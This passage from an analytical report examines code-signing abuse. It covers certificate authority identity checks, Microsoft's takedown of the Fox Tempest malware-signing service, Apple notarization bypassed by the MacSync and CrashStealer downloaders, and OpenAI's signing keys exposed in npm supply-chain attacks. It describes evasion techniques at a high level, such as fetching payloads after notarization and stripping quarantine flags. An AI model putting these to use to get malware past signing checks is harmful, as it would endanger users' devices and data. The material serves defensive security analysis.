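CA/Browser Forum rules require each CA to keep a database of certificates it has revoked for signing suspect code, and to refuse new certificates to anyone it has found intentionally signing such code. Exact name matching will miss a name that differs by only a comma, and a CA's database won't include its competitors' customers. Of the groups with several certificates, 1,255 involved more than one CA. Microsoft raised this problem at the March 2026 meeting and suggested requiring companies to supply a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard company number, which would make repeat offenders easier to trace.

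The study also found that one-year certificates made up 84% of the certificates that attackers got from CAs under stolen or fake identities, but only 29% of those on harmless software. Attackers have little reason to pay for three years when the CA may revoke the certificate after the first detection. This difference will disappear, because CAs can no longer issue two- and three-year certificates.

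### How well the causes are known

The researchers could assign a cause to only 536 of the 11,797 certificates that had signed malware, or 4.5%. Of these, 44% had stolen keys, 34% stolen identities and 21% fake identities. There is no good reason to think the other 95% divide the same way, because almost every label comes from a revocation with a specific reason code, and so from a CA that revokes certificates and gives reasons. More CAs have begun to do this, and 46% of revocations of certificates issued after 2020 include a reason. The reported growth in stolen and fake identities may therefore be partly due to more complete records.

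The revocation reason codes may be wrong. In 2015 Kotzias and colleagues found only two CAs using "key compromise", and 31% of the certificates those CAs marked that way had signed malware rather than unwanted programs. The researchers thought the CAs had probably applied the code to certificates obtained by deception, since a malware author would be unlikely to report a stolen key. Zhao and colleagues reply that the rules now set clearer requirements, and that the policies of Microsoft, Mozilla and two CAs match their own reading of the codes.

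The study also tested whether one certificate's label could safely be applied to others in the same group, and reports 100% accuracy. But this only shows that the labels within a group agree with each other. The 424 certificates labelled at first fell into 379 groups, so at most 45 groups contained two or more labelled certificates to compare. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. It describes adding 287 certificates to the first 424, which would make 711, but its final table has 602, including those that signed only unwanted programs.

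The division between stolen and fake identities depends on the OpenCorporates database, which covered 90% of a sample of 50 companies that the researchers checked by hand. If that rate holds, about 20 of the 114 "fake" companies really exist. Coverage may also vary by country. Armenia ranks second among fake identities but 85th among the owners of certificates on harmless software. The researchers suspect that CAs rely on weak company records there, but gaps in OpenCorporates could produce the same pattern. The method also has no category for criminals who register a real company and apply for a certificate in its name, so it would count the company as a stolen identity.

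### The chance that a signed file is malicious

The 2026 sample contains only files that antivirus engines had detected, and nobody knows how many they miss. Kim and colleagues (2018) estimated how many malware-signing certificates go unseen, using a technique that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one source lists 100 such certificates, another lists 80, and 40 are on both lists. The first source has half of the second's certificates, so it presumably has half of all certificates, which makes 200 in total. Together the two sources list only 140. Using data from Symantec and VirusTotal, the researchers estimated that the two had together seen about 36.5% of the certificates signing malware at a given time in 2017. The true share is probably lower, because security companies exchange samples, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

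Even a complete list of signed malware would not tell users how far to trust a signed file. They want to know the probability that a file is malicious given that it has a signature, which by Bayes' theorem is

P(malicious | signed) = P(signed | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(signed)

The study's data cannot be used to estimate the terms on the right. The researchers gathered the 3.2 million malicious files from malware collections, and 15,190,141 harmless signed files for comparison from download sites and the company's customers. Malicious files make up 17% of the total, but that share reflects how many files of each kind the researchers gathered.

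An illustrative example shows how much depends on the missing figures. Imagine 100,000 new programs, of which 1,000 are malicious, and suppose that 30% of the harmless ones have signatures. Both figures are invented. Kim and colleagues (2017) found a signature on about one in 67 of the files that Symantec's antivirus software had detected, or 1.5%. At that rate, 15 malicious programs and 29,700 harmless ones have signatures, and a signed program has a 15 in 29,715 chance of being malicious, or 0.05%. Kotzias and colleagues found signatures on 42% of the files in their collection, which would give 420 malicious signed programs and a chance of 1.4%. If 20% of all programs are malicious, the chances are much higher:

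| Share of malicious programs with a signature | 1% of programs malicious | 20% of programs malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 42% | 1.4% | 26% |

The answers differ by a factor of about 500. In the first row, a signature is evidence that a program is harmless, because harmless programs are signed 20 times as often as malicious ones. In the second row, it is weak evidence that a program is malicious, because malicious programs are signed more often than harmless ones. To narrow the range, researchers would need a random sample of the programs that people encounter, signed and unsigned, with a reliable verdict on each.

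### Earlier measurements

| | Kotzias and colleagues, 2015 | Kim and colleagues, 2017 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines that had to flag a file | More than 3 | At least 20 | At least 3 |
| Trusted certificates that signed malware | About 630 | 111 | 11,797 |
| Share of these revoked | 17% | 24% | 18% |

In 2015, signed malware was a small part of a larger problem with unwanted programs. Kotzias and colleagues examined 142,513 signed files, of which between 88% and 95% were unwanted programs. The makers of these programs had little trouble with the CAs' identity checks. Trusted CAs had issued the certificates for 99.8% of their signed files, compared with 37% of signed malware. One operation had obtained 97 certificates through 40 companies in six countries. The researchers also proposed hard revocation, which CAs used in 30% of the revocations in that study and in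 69.5% of those that Zhao and colleagues could check.

The 2017 study was the first to look systematically at malware alone. It counted a key as stolen if the certificate had signed both harmless programs and malware, and found 72 stolen keys, 22 stolen identities and five shell companies. The researchers wrote to 23 of the publishers, and five of the eight who replied had not known about the abuse. Stolen keys made up 65% of the certificates in the 2017 study and 44% of the labelled ones in the 2026 study, but the two studies defined theft so differently that these figures are weak evidence of a trend.

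Zhao and colleagues note that the revocation rate is lower than in 2017. But with only 27 revocations among 111 certificates, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 33% because of sampling error alone, and the 2017 study counted only files that many more engines had flagged. The safest reading is that CAs have revoked between a sixth and a quarter of the known malware-signing certificates in all three studies. They have also been slow to revoke. Kim and colleagues (2018) found that half of the revocations they could date came more than 38 days after the malware was first detected, and the slowest took over four years.

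The 2017 study also examined who controlled the certificates. Of 116 malware families, 103 used only one certificate, and the researchers concluded that malware authors mostly held their own certificates rather than relying on signing services. But the sample had only 189 correctly signed files, fewer than two per family on average, so most families had little chance of showing more than one certificate. By 2018 the same group cited underground prices of $350 to $1,000 for a standard certificate.

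## Fox Tempest: signatures sold to criminals

By 2025 criminals could pay to have their malware signed without handling a certificate themselves. Fox Tempest is Microsoft's name for a group that sold this service from at least May of that year. According to Microsoft, the group got its certificates from Microsoft's own signing service, very likely under stolen identities, and some of the malware it signed led to ransomware attacks. The group got past the identity check required for a certificate, so it didn't need to steal a software company's key.

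### How a CA checks a publisher

The CA/Browser Forum's current rules, dated June 2026, set two levels of checks for organisations. For an ordinary certificate, the CA confirms the organisation's legal identity and address from a government register, a reliable database, a site visit, or a letter from someone like an accountant or lawyer. It then asks the organisation, using verified contact details, whether the request is genuine. If the organisation is less than three years old, the CA also checks the applicant's identity, usually with a passport or other photo ID. Individuals can get ordinary certificates too, for instance by sending a copy of their ID and a photo of themselves holding it.

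Extended validation (EV) is open only to organisations. The CA must confirm that the applicant legally exists, has a place of business and actually does business. Three years on a company register, a listing in a business database or a bank account is enough to prove the last of these, so that condition is fairly easy to meet. For general partnerships and sole traders, an owner or senior officer normally has to show identity documents in person, for example to a notary. Finally, someone who did not collect the documents reviews the file for discrepancies.

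Most of this establishes that a company exists, which an impostor can prove with the real company's public records. It is harder to show that the applicant speaks for the company, and CAs often rely on a phone call for that. Microsoft told the CA/Browser Forum in March 2026 that it wants to abolish phone checks because they depend on human judgment and AI can imitate voices. Scott Rea of the CA eMudhra replied that a phone number is good evidence of identity in countries where people need a passport to buy a SIM card. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, another CA, answered that attackers pick countries without such rules.

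The rules also let a publisher leave its private key with a signing service. The service must keep the key in certified hardware, may not hand it over, and must require strong authentication before each use. The 460-day limit on certificates came from Microsoft, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) records seven CAs in favour, two abstentions and no votes against. CAs can issue a new certificate without a new identity check, because they can reuse the checks for an ordinary certificate for up to 825 days and most of those for an EV certificate for up to 398.

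### How Windows uses the publisher's name

When a user opens a downloaded program, the Windows feature SmartScreen checks its reputation. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), a study of the underground trade in certificates, described how this worked at the time. Programs with a good record ran without a warning, but SmartScreen showed one for any unknown program from an unknown publisher, even if the signature was valid. The certificate had its own reputation, so a publisher could build it up with one program and carry it over to the next.

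EV certificates started out with a good reputation, which made them attractive to criminals. To build a reputation for an ordinary certificate, malware authors first had to sign something harmless and get people to install it. One seller said this took 2,000 to 3,000 installations, and another charged $800, twice the normal price, for a certificate that already had a reputation. Kozák and colleagues point out that this practice undermines a common test for stolen keys, which Kim and colleagues used in 2017, because a certificate that has signed both harmless programs and malware may have belonged to a criminal all along.

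EV seems to have lost its advantage. Microsoft's representative told a CA/Browser Forum meeting in March 2026 that the company values EV for the identity, not for any preferential treatment by its security software. In the long term, Microsoft wants a single kind of certificate, with checks about as strict as those for EV, that individuals and open-source projects can also get.

### The service and its customers

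Fox Tempest abused Microsoft's Artifact Signing service, which was called Trusted Signing until January 2026, when Microsoft renamed it and made it generally available (annilayan, 2026, *Simplifying Code Signing for Windows Apps*). Developers prove their identity once and then send in files to be signed, while Microsoft manages the keys and certificates. According to Microsoft's *Artifact Signing FAQ*, publicly trusted certificates are available to organisations in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and to individual developers in the United States and Canada.

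Fox Tempest set up hundreds of accounts and created more than 1,000 certificates, each valid for 72 hours. Its customers uploaded malware to a website and received signed files in return. In February 2026 the group moved them to virtual machines that it had rented from a hosting company. Microsoft reports three price plans, at $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, and customers who paid more moved up the queue. (The description of a screenshot in the same report gives $7,500, $8,500 and $9,500 instead.)

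The group advertised EV certificates, but Microsoft says Artifact Signing has never issued any. Either customers paid for EV signatures and received non-EV ones, or the group had a second source of certificates that Microsoft doesn't describe.

Microsoft's reports differ on how the group passed the identity checks. According to the technical report, the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada, because the checks are detailed. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* mentions fabricated identities and the impersonation of legitimate organisations. The remedy depends on the method, since a CA can catch an invented company by checking registers more carefully, but needs better proof of the applicant's identity to catch someone using a real person's or company's details.

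One of the best-documented customers is a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, which began using the service as early as June 2025. It bought advertisements that led people searching for Microsoft Teams to fake download pages. The signed installer on those pages gave the attackers lasting remote access to the victim's computer, and in some cases they then deployed the Rhysida ransomware.

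A careful user might have noticed the wrong publisher name, since certificates from Artifact Signing have to show the name that Microsoft validated. But the certificates also named Microsoft, as their issuer. Someone who looked up the details of a fake Teams installer and saw "Microsoft" could easily have taken this as confirmation that the installer was genuine.

Microsoft says the service helped infect thousands of machines and brought in millions of dollars. It also mentions Rhysida's attacks on the British Library in 2023 and Seattle-Tacoma International Airport in 2024, but the service didn't exist yet. Microsoft doesn't compare how often signed and unsigned copies of the same malware succeeded, so the number of infections the signatures caused is unknown. The prices are perhaps the best evidence that the signatures made a difference, because criminals would be unlikely to pay $5,000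 for something that didn't work.

### What a 72-hour certificate limits

Shweta explains in *need to extend the certificate profile validity on*, a reply on Microsoft's support forum, that the service renews certificates every day and lets them expire after 72 hours to limit abuse. This works well against theft, because someone who copies a key on Monday can't use it to make valid signatures after Thursday. Revocation also does less damage, because each certificate covers at most three days of a publisher's work. After the Stuxnet case, Verisign had to weigh stopping the worm's drivers against disrupting everything Realtek had signed over a much longer period.

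Fox Tempest didn't need to copy a key, because the signing service treated it as a customer in good standing. It could get a new certificate every day for as long as an account's identity check remained valid. An ordinary check can be reused for up to 825 days, so one account could yield up to 825 certificates. Fox Tempest seems to have got far fewer, perhaps ten or fewer per account on average, given that it had hundreds of accounts. Microsoft may have closed many accounts quickly, or the group may have switched between them to avoid attention.

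The 72-hour validity period also limits only when someone can sign, not how long the signature lasts. One of Fox Tempest's certificates was valid from 19 to 22 February 2026. If the group signed and timestamped a file in those three days, a victim who downloaded it a year later would still see a valid signature unless someone had revoked the certificate, as Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management* confirms.

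Signed files circulated for much longer than three days. Microsoft lists two certificates that it first saw on 18 and 21 March 2026 and last saw on 11 May, more than seven weeks later. Microsoft doesn't say whether Windows still accepted the signatures at that point.

Microsoft explains that deleting the settings under which an account signs files stops new signatures but leaves earlier ones valid. It therefore had to revoke the certificates as well as close the accounts, and it says it has revoked more than 1,000. Choosing the revocation date is simple in a case like this, because a hard revocation harms no legitimate publisher.

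### The certificate trade in 2017

Criminals had bought certificates for years before Fox Tempest. Kozák and colleagues searched 28 forums, six link directories and four general marketplaces, and found four leading sellers. One of them opened an online shop in August 2017, and the researchers recorded its stock every five minutes for 104 days. In that time the shop sold 41 certificates for $16,150: 29 from the CA Comodo at $350 each and 12 from Thawte at $500 each. EV certificates cost between $1,600 and $3,000, partly because the seller had to mail the hardware token that held the key.

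The sellers said their certificates were newly issued by a CA, not stolen. To test this, the researchers collected 14,221 correctly signed malware files from 2017, which carried 1,163 different certificates. Timestamps showed when 603 of these certificates were first used on malware. A thief might steal a key at any point in a certificate's life, but someone who buys a new certificate for malware will probably use it soon. The researchers found a sharp peak in first uses early on, with about 60% of the certificates used to sign malware within their first month. The paper's summary gives this figure for all the abused certificates, but the detailed results give it only for the largest group of connected malware families, which accounted for 70% of them.

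The researchers also tried to trace the shop's certificates, which the seller said all named British companies, to actual malware. Of the malware certificates issued while the researchers were watching the shop, five came from Thawte and named a British company. All five were issued on days when the shop added a Thawte certificate to its stock. The shop added only 11 Thawte certificates in the whole period, so the chance that five unrelated certificates would all match is about 1 in 15,000, even counting only working days. The companies were young, some only about a month old, and most had nothing to do with software. The researchers could not tell whether the seller had set them up or was impersonating them.

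This is good evidence that criminals were getting many certificates directly from CAs. The data don't establish the paper's further conclusion that buying from underground sellers had become the main method by 2017. A malware author who deceived a CA without a middleman would produce the same early peak, and the researchers could link only five certificates to a seller.

| | Online shop, 2017 | Fox Tempest, 2025–26 |
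|---|---|---|
| What customers paid for | A certificate and its key | Signatures on their files |
| Price | $350 or $500 | $5,000 to $9,000 |
| Certificate lifetime | Usually one to three years | 72 hours |
| Known volume | 41 certificates in 104 days | Over 1,000 certificates in about a year |

The prices are hard to compare because Microsoft doesn't say how many signatures a plan included, but the product had clearly changed from certificates to signatures. In 2017 the researchers looked for services that signed malware on request and found none, although earlier reports had mentioned some. Stricter rules on key storage are one likely reason for the change, since a seller who can't hand over a key can still use it to sign customers' files. The shop could deliver an ordinary certificate and its key online, but since June 2023 new keys have had to stay in hardware, and Artifact Signing never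 releases its keys.

### After the takedown

In May 2026 Microsoft unsealed a lawsuit in New York, seized Fox Tempest's website, took hundreds of its virtual machines offline and blocked access to a site that hosted its code. It had been tracking the group since September 2025, about four months after the service began. Because the signing happened on its own systems, Microsoft could see that all of it went through an email address supplied by the group and a very small number of internet addresses. A CA that mails a hardware token to a publisher has no such record of what the publisher signs.

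Microsoft says it has also removed fraudulent accounts, strengthened its identity checks and limited how people can reuse this kind of access, but it doesn't explain what applicants now have to prove. Criminals complained of trouble getting access, which suggests the measures had some effect. But the group also tried to move its customers to another company's signing service, so some of the abuse may have gone elsewhere. Microsoft's reports contain no before-and-after figures, and the evidence since May is anecdotal.

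Fake installers remained in use. *Counterfeit installers to system compromise* (Jomadkar, 2026) described a campaign active in September that imitated software companies' download pages, although such campaigns can also work with unsigned files.

A case from November bears more directly on identity checks. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026), an analysis written by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, describes malware disguised as an advertising contract. One of its files had a valid signature from a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. Artifact Signing doesn't issue EV certificates, so this one must have come from elsewhere. The "ANS" in the practice's name means it is a general partnership, so the CA should normally have required one of the partners to show identity documents in person. The attackers may have obtained a certificate that the practice itself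 had ordered, but chiropractors rarely need to sign software, so an impostor more likely passed the stricter checks too.

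## Apple notarization and the MacSync stealer

Apple checks both the developer and the code of Mac software distributed outside the App Store, whereas the certificate authorities that vouch for Windows publishers don't examine the code. Apple issues the developer's certificate, and since 2018 it has run a service called notarization that scans software before developers distribute it. In December 2025, Jamf, which makes management and security software for Apple devices, described an app that had passed this scan and then downloaded a password-stealing program.

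### From Developer ID to first launch

Developers who distribute Mac apps themselves join Apple's developer programme and get a Developer ID certificate, which contains their name and a ten-character Team ID. They sign the app with this certificate and include a timestamp. Apple also requires them to switch on the "hardened runtime", which restricts what the app can do while it runs. For example, the app can't load other developers' code libraries unless it declares an exception.

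The developer then uploads the app to Apple's notary service. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* describes an automated system that scans for malicious content and signing errors, usually in less than an hour. If it finds no problem, it issues a ticket. The developer normally attaches the ticket to the app, and Apple also publishes it online.

When a user first opens the downloaded app, macOS's Gatekeeper checks that it comes from an identified developer, that Apple has notarized it and that nobody has altered it. Gatekeeper then asks the user to confirm. If the app has no notarization ticket, macOS refuses to open it by default, but Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* notes that users can override this unless their organisation prevents it. During 2019, Apple phased in the notarization requirement, which covers all Developer ID software built after 1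 June of that year.

macOS also has a built-in antivirus tool, XProtect, which compares apps with patterns that Apple has written for known malware. According to Apple, XProtect checks every app at first launch. Howard Oakley, who writes a detailed blog about macOS, reported an exception in October 2025. In a summary in The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization*, he writes that macOS Tahoe, the version then current, doesn't run these checks on newly downloaded apps that Apple has notarized. If he is right, a ticket also spares an app a second scan on the user's own computer.

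### What the scan covers

Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* says that Apple scans for "known malware" and issues a ticket if it finds none. New malware can therefore pass, and so can old malware that its authors have changed enough. Apple's documentation for developers describes the check more broadly, as one for "malicious components".

Apple states that notarization "is not App Review", the process for apps in its own store, which involves human reviewers. Thomas Reed concluded in Malwarebytes' *Apple's notarization process fails to protect* that no human could be involved in notarization, because his own submissions usually took less than a couple of minutes. Apple also requires App Store apps, but not independently distributed ones, to run in a sandbox, which limits their access to other apps' data. Even so, Oakley warned in April 2026 that some fraudulent apps had come from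 the App Store.

Apple's *Protecting Users from Suspicious Software* restricts how independently distributed software may behave. For example, it prohibits installing components that the developer hasn't clearly described and helping to distribute other malware. Developers agree to such terms when they join the programme, but scanning an uploaded file can't show whether they will follow them.

Apple doesn't disclose how the scan works, which Reed thought reasonable because attackers would use the details to avoid detection. The service may sometimes run the apps it receives. Michael Tsai's *Dynamic Notarization Checks?* (2026) quotes a developer, Tyler Hall, whose server was receiving traffic from his builds while they waited over two hours for notarization, which usually took a few minutes. This is one developer's observation, and running an app would not necessarily catch one that downloads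 its harmful part, since the attacker can leave a harmless file on the server until Apple issues the notarization ticket.

### How Apple withdraws approval

If an app turns out to be malicious, Apple can revoke the developer's certificate, or it can block that app alone by issuing a revocation ticket that contains the app's hash. According to Apple's *Notarization*, the original ticket stays attached to the app, but the revocation overrides it. Macs collect revocation tickets in the background, so Gatekeeper can block an app offline if the ticket has already arrived. The user sees a message headed "Malware Blocked".

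When a thief signs malware with a real developer's key, Apple can block the malicious file alone, so the developer's own releases can keep working. Verisign, by contrast, could only revoke Realtek's whole certificate. But Apple's revocation ticket doesn't cover even a slightly altered copy of the file, so Apple also writes XProtect rules that can recognise variants and applies them to software it has already notarized.

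### The MacSync app

MacSync is an infostealer, a program that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to its operators. It emerged in April 2025 as Mac.C, according to a news report quoted in Michael Tsai's *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* (2025). At first, its operators had little need for a certificate because they persuaded victims to drag a file into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, or to paste in a command from a web page, a trick known as ClickFix.

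*From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) describes a version of MacSync that worked without Terminal. It came as an installer for a messaging program called zk-call, and the app inside had a valid Developer ID signature and Apple's notarization. The installer window still displayed instructions to right-click the app and choose Open, a familiar way to bypass Gatekeeper that was unnecessary for this app.

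The app was a small downloader written in Apple's programming language Swift, and the attackers had added PDF files to make the package look more substantial. When a user opened it, the app:

1. checked for an internet connection and quit if there was none, probably to avoid running on isolated test machines;
2. stopped if it had already run within about the last hour;
3. downloaded a script from the attackers' server into a temporary folder;
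4. removed the "quarantine" flag, which macOS uses to mark downloaded files for checking, and confirmed that the file was the expected kind of script;
5. ran the script and then deleted it.

Jamf had seen the script in earlier MacSync attacks. A scan might have detected it if it had been inside the app, but Apple received only the downloader. All three of Gatekeeper's checks gave correct results: a registered developer had signed the app, nobody had altered it, and Apple had found no known malware in it.

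Jamf noticed the app because one of its rules detects disguised shell scripts as they run. On VirusTotal, some samples were detected by only one antivirus engine and others by up to 13. None of the app's hashes was on Apple's revocation list when Xhaflaire checked. Jamf reported the Team ID to Apple, which then revoked the certificate.

Nobody has established how the attackers got a Developer ID. They could have registered under a false name, bought an account or broken into one. Apple's notary team warns in *Q&A with the Mac notary service team*, reposted by Progressive Robot, that attackers pose as consultants or employees and ask to join developers' teams.

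### CrashStealer and the first notarized malware

Seven months later, Jamf found the same method in use with different malware. *CrashStealer* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a notarized app called Werkbit. Its disk image was also signed, which is unusual for malware. The app fetched a command from GitHub, which many developers use, so the connection looked ordinary. The command downloaded a script, which then downloaded the infostealer, disguised as Apple's crash reporter. CrashStealer prompted the user for their login password, checked it immediately, and repeated the prompt until the password was correct. It then searched for data from about 80 cryptocurrency wallet extensions and 14 password managers.

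The attackers notarized only the first app. Their script replaced the infostealer's signature with an "ad hoc" one, which anyone can make without a certificate and which names no publisher. The infostealer later made a copy of itself to run at each login and signed that copy ad hoc too. Each new signature changes the file's hash but not its code, so a revocation ticket for one copy won't necessarily block another. Jamf first saw the infostealer in May, well before it identified the notarized app, and the website offering Werkbit dates only from late June. Visitors needed a meeting PIN to download Werkbit, which would also have kept most researchers away.

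In the first known case, the package that Apple scanned already contained the malware. In August 2020 Peter Dantini noticed that the site homebrew.sh, whose name resembles that of a popular tool for installing Mac software, was spreading notarized adware. The security researcher Patrick Wardle published the finding in *Apple Approved Malware* (2020). The installer posed as Adobe Flash and contained Shlayer, then the most commonly detected malware on Macs. Shlayer was known malware, but its developers changed it often. Oakley, quoted in Michael Tsai's *Notarized Mac Malware* (2020), pointed out that several experts had already judged fixed patterns unsuitable for detecting it.

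Apple revoked the certificates on Friday 28 August. On Sunday the campaign was still running with a nearly identical installer, which Apple had also notarized. Wardle's post, as quoted in Mac Performance Guide (2020), shows that the attackers signed this installer on Friday afternoon, probably after the revocation. The antivirus company Intego counted dozens of notarized samples from that month.

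| | Shlayer, 2020 | MacSync, 2025 | CrashStealer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Adobe Flash installer | Messaging program | Werkbit installer |
| Location of the main malware during Apple's scan | Inside the package | On the attackers' server | On the attackers' server |
| First sign of trouble | A user noticed the website | A script ran on a Mac | Someone uploaded the infostealer to VirusTotal |
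| Response | Apple revoked the certificates, but new notarized copies followed | Apple revoked the certificate after Jamf's report | Jamf reported the Team ID to Apple |

### The dispute over security theater

The Mac developer Jeff Johnson considers notarization "security theater", a measure that burdens honest developers and looks protective while malware gets through. After Jamf's MacSync report, he pointed out that he had predicted such an attack in 2019. He mainly argues that Apple can scan only what a developer uploads. Malware authors control both the upload and the server that the app contacts later, so they can submit a harmless downloader and deliver the harmful code once they have a notarization ticket. A better scanner would not solve this, because the harmful code isn't in the uploaded file.

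Oakley had replied to Johnson's original post in The Eclectic Light Company's *There's more to notarization than that* (2019). His main concern was hijacked copies of legitimate apps. Without notarization, an attacker could buy a Developer ID cheaply on the black market, alter a popular app and replace the genuine download with the altered version. With notarization, the attacker has to send the altered version to Apple, which may notice that the wrong developer is submitting it. An attacker who uses the real developer's account has to hide Apple's notifications from that developer. If the app still gets through, Apple has a complete copy and a record to use in the cleanup.

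Oakley was partly guessing about what Apple does with the submissions. Apple confirms that it keeps an audit trail of the software distributed with each key, and that having a developer's older releases helps it tell genuine versions from altered ones. It doesn't say that it compares the submitter's location or habits, as he supposed. His argument also applies less well to MacSync and CrashStealer, whose makers presented their apps as new products rather than as versions of a genuine developer's software.

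In a follow-up a week after his first reaction, Johnson moved part of the way towards Oakley. He still called notarization theater as a defence against people who deliberately distribute malware, but he accepted that it could stop developers from unknowingly shipping known malware. This happened in 2015 with XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools that infected the apps people built with it. The scan would help only after someone had identified the malware, so it would probably have missed SUNBURST, which was new when SolarWinds signed it.

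Apple could already revoke Developer ID certificates before notarization existed, which weakens the argument for notarization as a way to block malware. It revoked certificates in response to both Shlayer and MacSync. Notarization adds the ability to block individual versions of a program and to search past submissions for related files. Tsai suggested in 2020 that this search might be the real benefit, since Apple could disable related malware before it spread widely. With MacSync, such a search could find similar downloaders but not the script, which Apple never received.

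The sooner Apple blocks a malicious app, the more infections it prevents. Suppose a campaign would infect 200 Macs a day for 30 days, or 6,000 in all. Blocking the app after two days would prevent 5,600 infections, while blocking it after 20 days would prevent 2,000. Blocking prevents fewer infections if the attackers have another notarized copy ready, as they did in 2020. It also doesn't help people whose passwords the attackers already have.

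To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how many malicious apps the scan rejects, how long notarized malware circulates before Apple blocks it, and how many Macs open it in that time. They would also need to know how often Apple finds malware by searching its own records rather than through a report from a company like Jamf. Apple could work out most of these figures but doesn't appear to have published them. Published cases are a poor substitute because they cover only malware that passed the scan, and only Apple and the attackers see the rejections.

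The indirect evidence is mixed. The security company Red Canary considers Gatekeeper very good at stopping un-notarized apps, and reports that attackers responded in 2025 by getting victims to paste commands. If notarization tickets were free and easy to get, fewer attackers would have needed to change methods. But pasted commands may be cheaper than maintaining developer accounts, and a rule that required only a Developer ID might have had the same effect. Oakley's observation in 2026 that fraudulent apps are "commonly notarised" suggests that the scan is easy to pass. MacSync also remained active after losing its certificate. Microsoft's *Hunting MacSync Stealer infrastructure through behavioral pivots* (2026), published in August, connects more than 30 web domains to it and lists ClickFix among its topics.

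On balance, Johnson is right about prevention when the attacker writes the app, as the MacSync and CrashStealer cases show. The record and the power to block are advantages, but nobody outside Apple can say how many infections they have prevented.

### New protections in 2026

Several of Apple's changes in 2026 dealt with what happens after a malicious program starts, or with attacks that don't involve an app at all. In February, Apple added XProtect rules for two variants of Atomic Stealer, another infostealer, and increased the number of rules for scripts to 19, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple has released an update to XProtect for all macOS* (2026). In the spring, macOS 26.4 added protection against pasted commands. Attackers adapted quickly. Tsai's *Posts Tagged “Malware”* has an entry on the new protection dated 3 April and another, dated six days later, on ClickFix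 attacks that used Apple's Script Editor instead of Terminal.

A larger change came in August with version 5354 of XProtect. Since macOS Ventura, XProtect had been able to detect suspicious behavior, such as a program opening a browser's data folder, but it only reported this to Apple. The new version contains rules for blocking such access. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) lists eight protected apps: the browsers Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox, the chat program Discord, and three cryptocurrency wallets. For each one, Apple specifies a data folder and the Team ID and signing identifiers of the programs that may open it.

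This is a narrower use of publisher identity than notarization. macOS only has to check whether the program trying to read Chrome's data has Google's signature, not judge whether the program is harmless. A notarized downloader would fail that test, and so would a script or an infostealer with an ad hoc signature. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), Oakley reads the change as an implicit admission that notarization has limits. He doubts Apple could extend such rules to all software but thinks they could be worthwhile for the widely used apps that attackers most often target.

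The rules seem to take effect only in macOS 27, which Apple released on 14 September 2026 and which doesn't run on Macs with Intel processors. They would probably have kept CrashStealer out of the data of four of the browsers it targeted, but Opera and Vivaldi were not on the first list. The rules also don't cover the user's documents or the keychain, where macOS stores passwords, and CrashStealer copied both. Users can also allow blocked programs in the privacy settings. Some people have legitimate reasons to do so, such as editing Firefox's configuration files by hand, but attackers who can trick a victim into giving an infostealer their login password may also be able to trick them into changing a setting.

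## OpenAI's exposed signing certificates in 2026

Malware like MacSync would be more convincing with the signature of a company that users already trust. In the spring of 2026, two attacks on open-source software exposed OpenAI's signing keys to malware. OpenAI replaced its certificates both times but gave Mac users about a month before the old ones were due to stop working.

A signing certificate is public, and every signed app includes a copy. When companies say that someone exposed or stole a "signing certificate", they usually mean the private key, or a file that contains both the key and the certificate.

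### The Axios attack

Axios is a free JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. Developers download it more than 100 million times a week from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attribute the compromise of Axios to UNC1069, a group with links to North Korea that is mainly motivated by money.

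Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, reposted the Axios lead maintainer's account of the attack to a security mailing list. Someone posing as a company founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting with what seemed to be several people. During the meeting he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date, and the update he installed gave the attackers control. They used his npm account to publish a malicious version of Axios, 1.14.1, at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and a malicious version of an older release line about 40 minutes later. When users reported the problem, the attackers used his account to delete the reports. npm removed both versions at 03:15.

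The malicious versions of axios pulled in an extra package that ran a script as soon as it was installed. The script downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux and then tried to delete itself. According to SafeDep's *axios Compromised*, the attackers bypassed the project's automated build system and its signed provenance attestations. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that the security company Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines.

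An automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran Axios version 1.14.1. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job had access to the signing certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex, its command-line version and the web browser Atlas. OpenAI blamed two mistakes in the job's configuration. The job referred to a component by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have blocked version 1.14.1, which was available for only three hours.

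### The TanStack attack

OpenAI revoked the old Mac certificate on 8 May. On 11 May, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in 9to5Mac's *PSA*, attackers compromised TanStack, another popular set of JavaScript libraries. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware reached two employees' devices and then some of the internal code repositories that those employees could open. It took "limited credential material" from the repositories, which also held signing certificates. The main text of *Our response* lists certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, while the questions and answers below it add Android and refer to signing "keys".

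OpenAI had been introducing a minimum package age and other protections since the Axios attack, but the two devices didn't have them yet. The exposed Mac certificate was apparently the replacement from April. ChatGPT version 1.2026.051 was the first signed with that replacement, and version 1.2026.118 was the last signed with the certificate that OpenAI withdrew after the TanStack attack. Mac users who had updated in April therefore had to update again.

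### Exposure, theft and misuse

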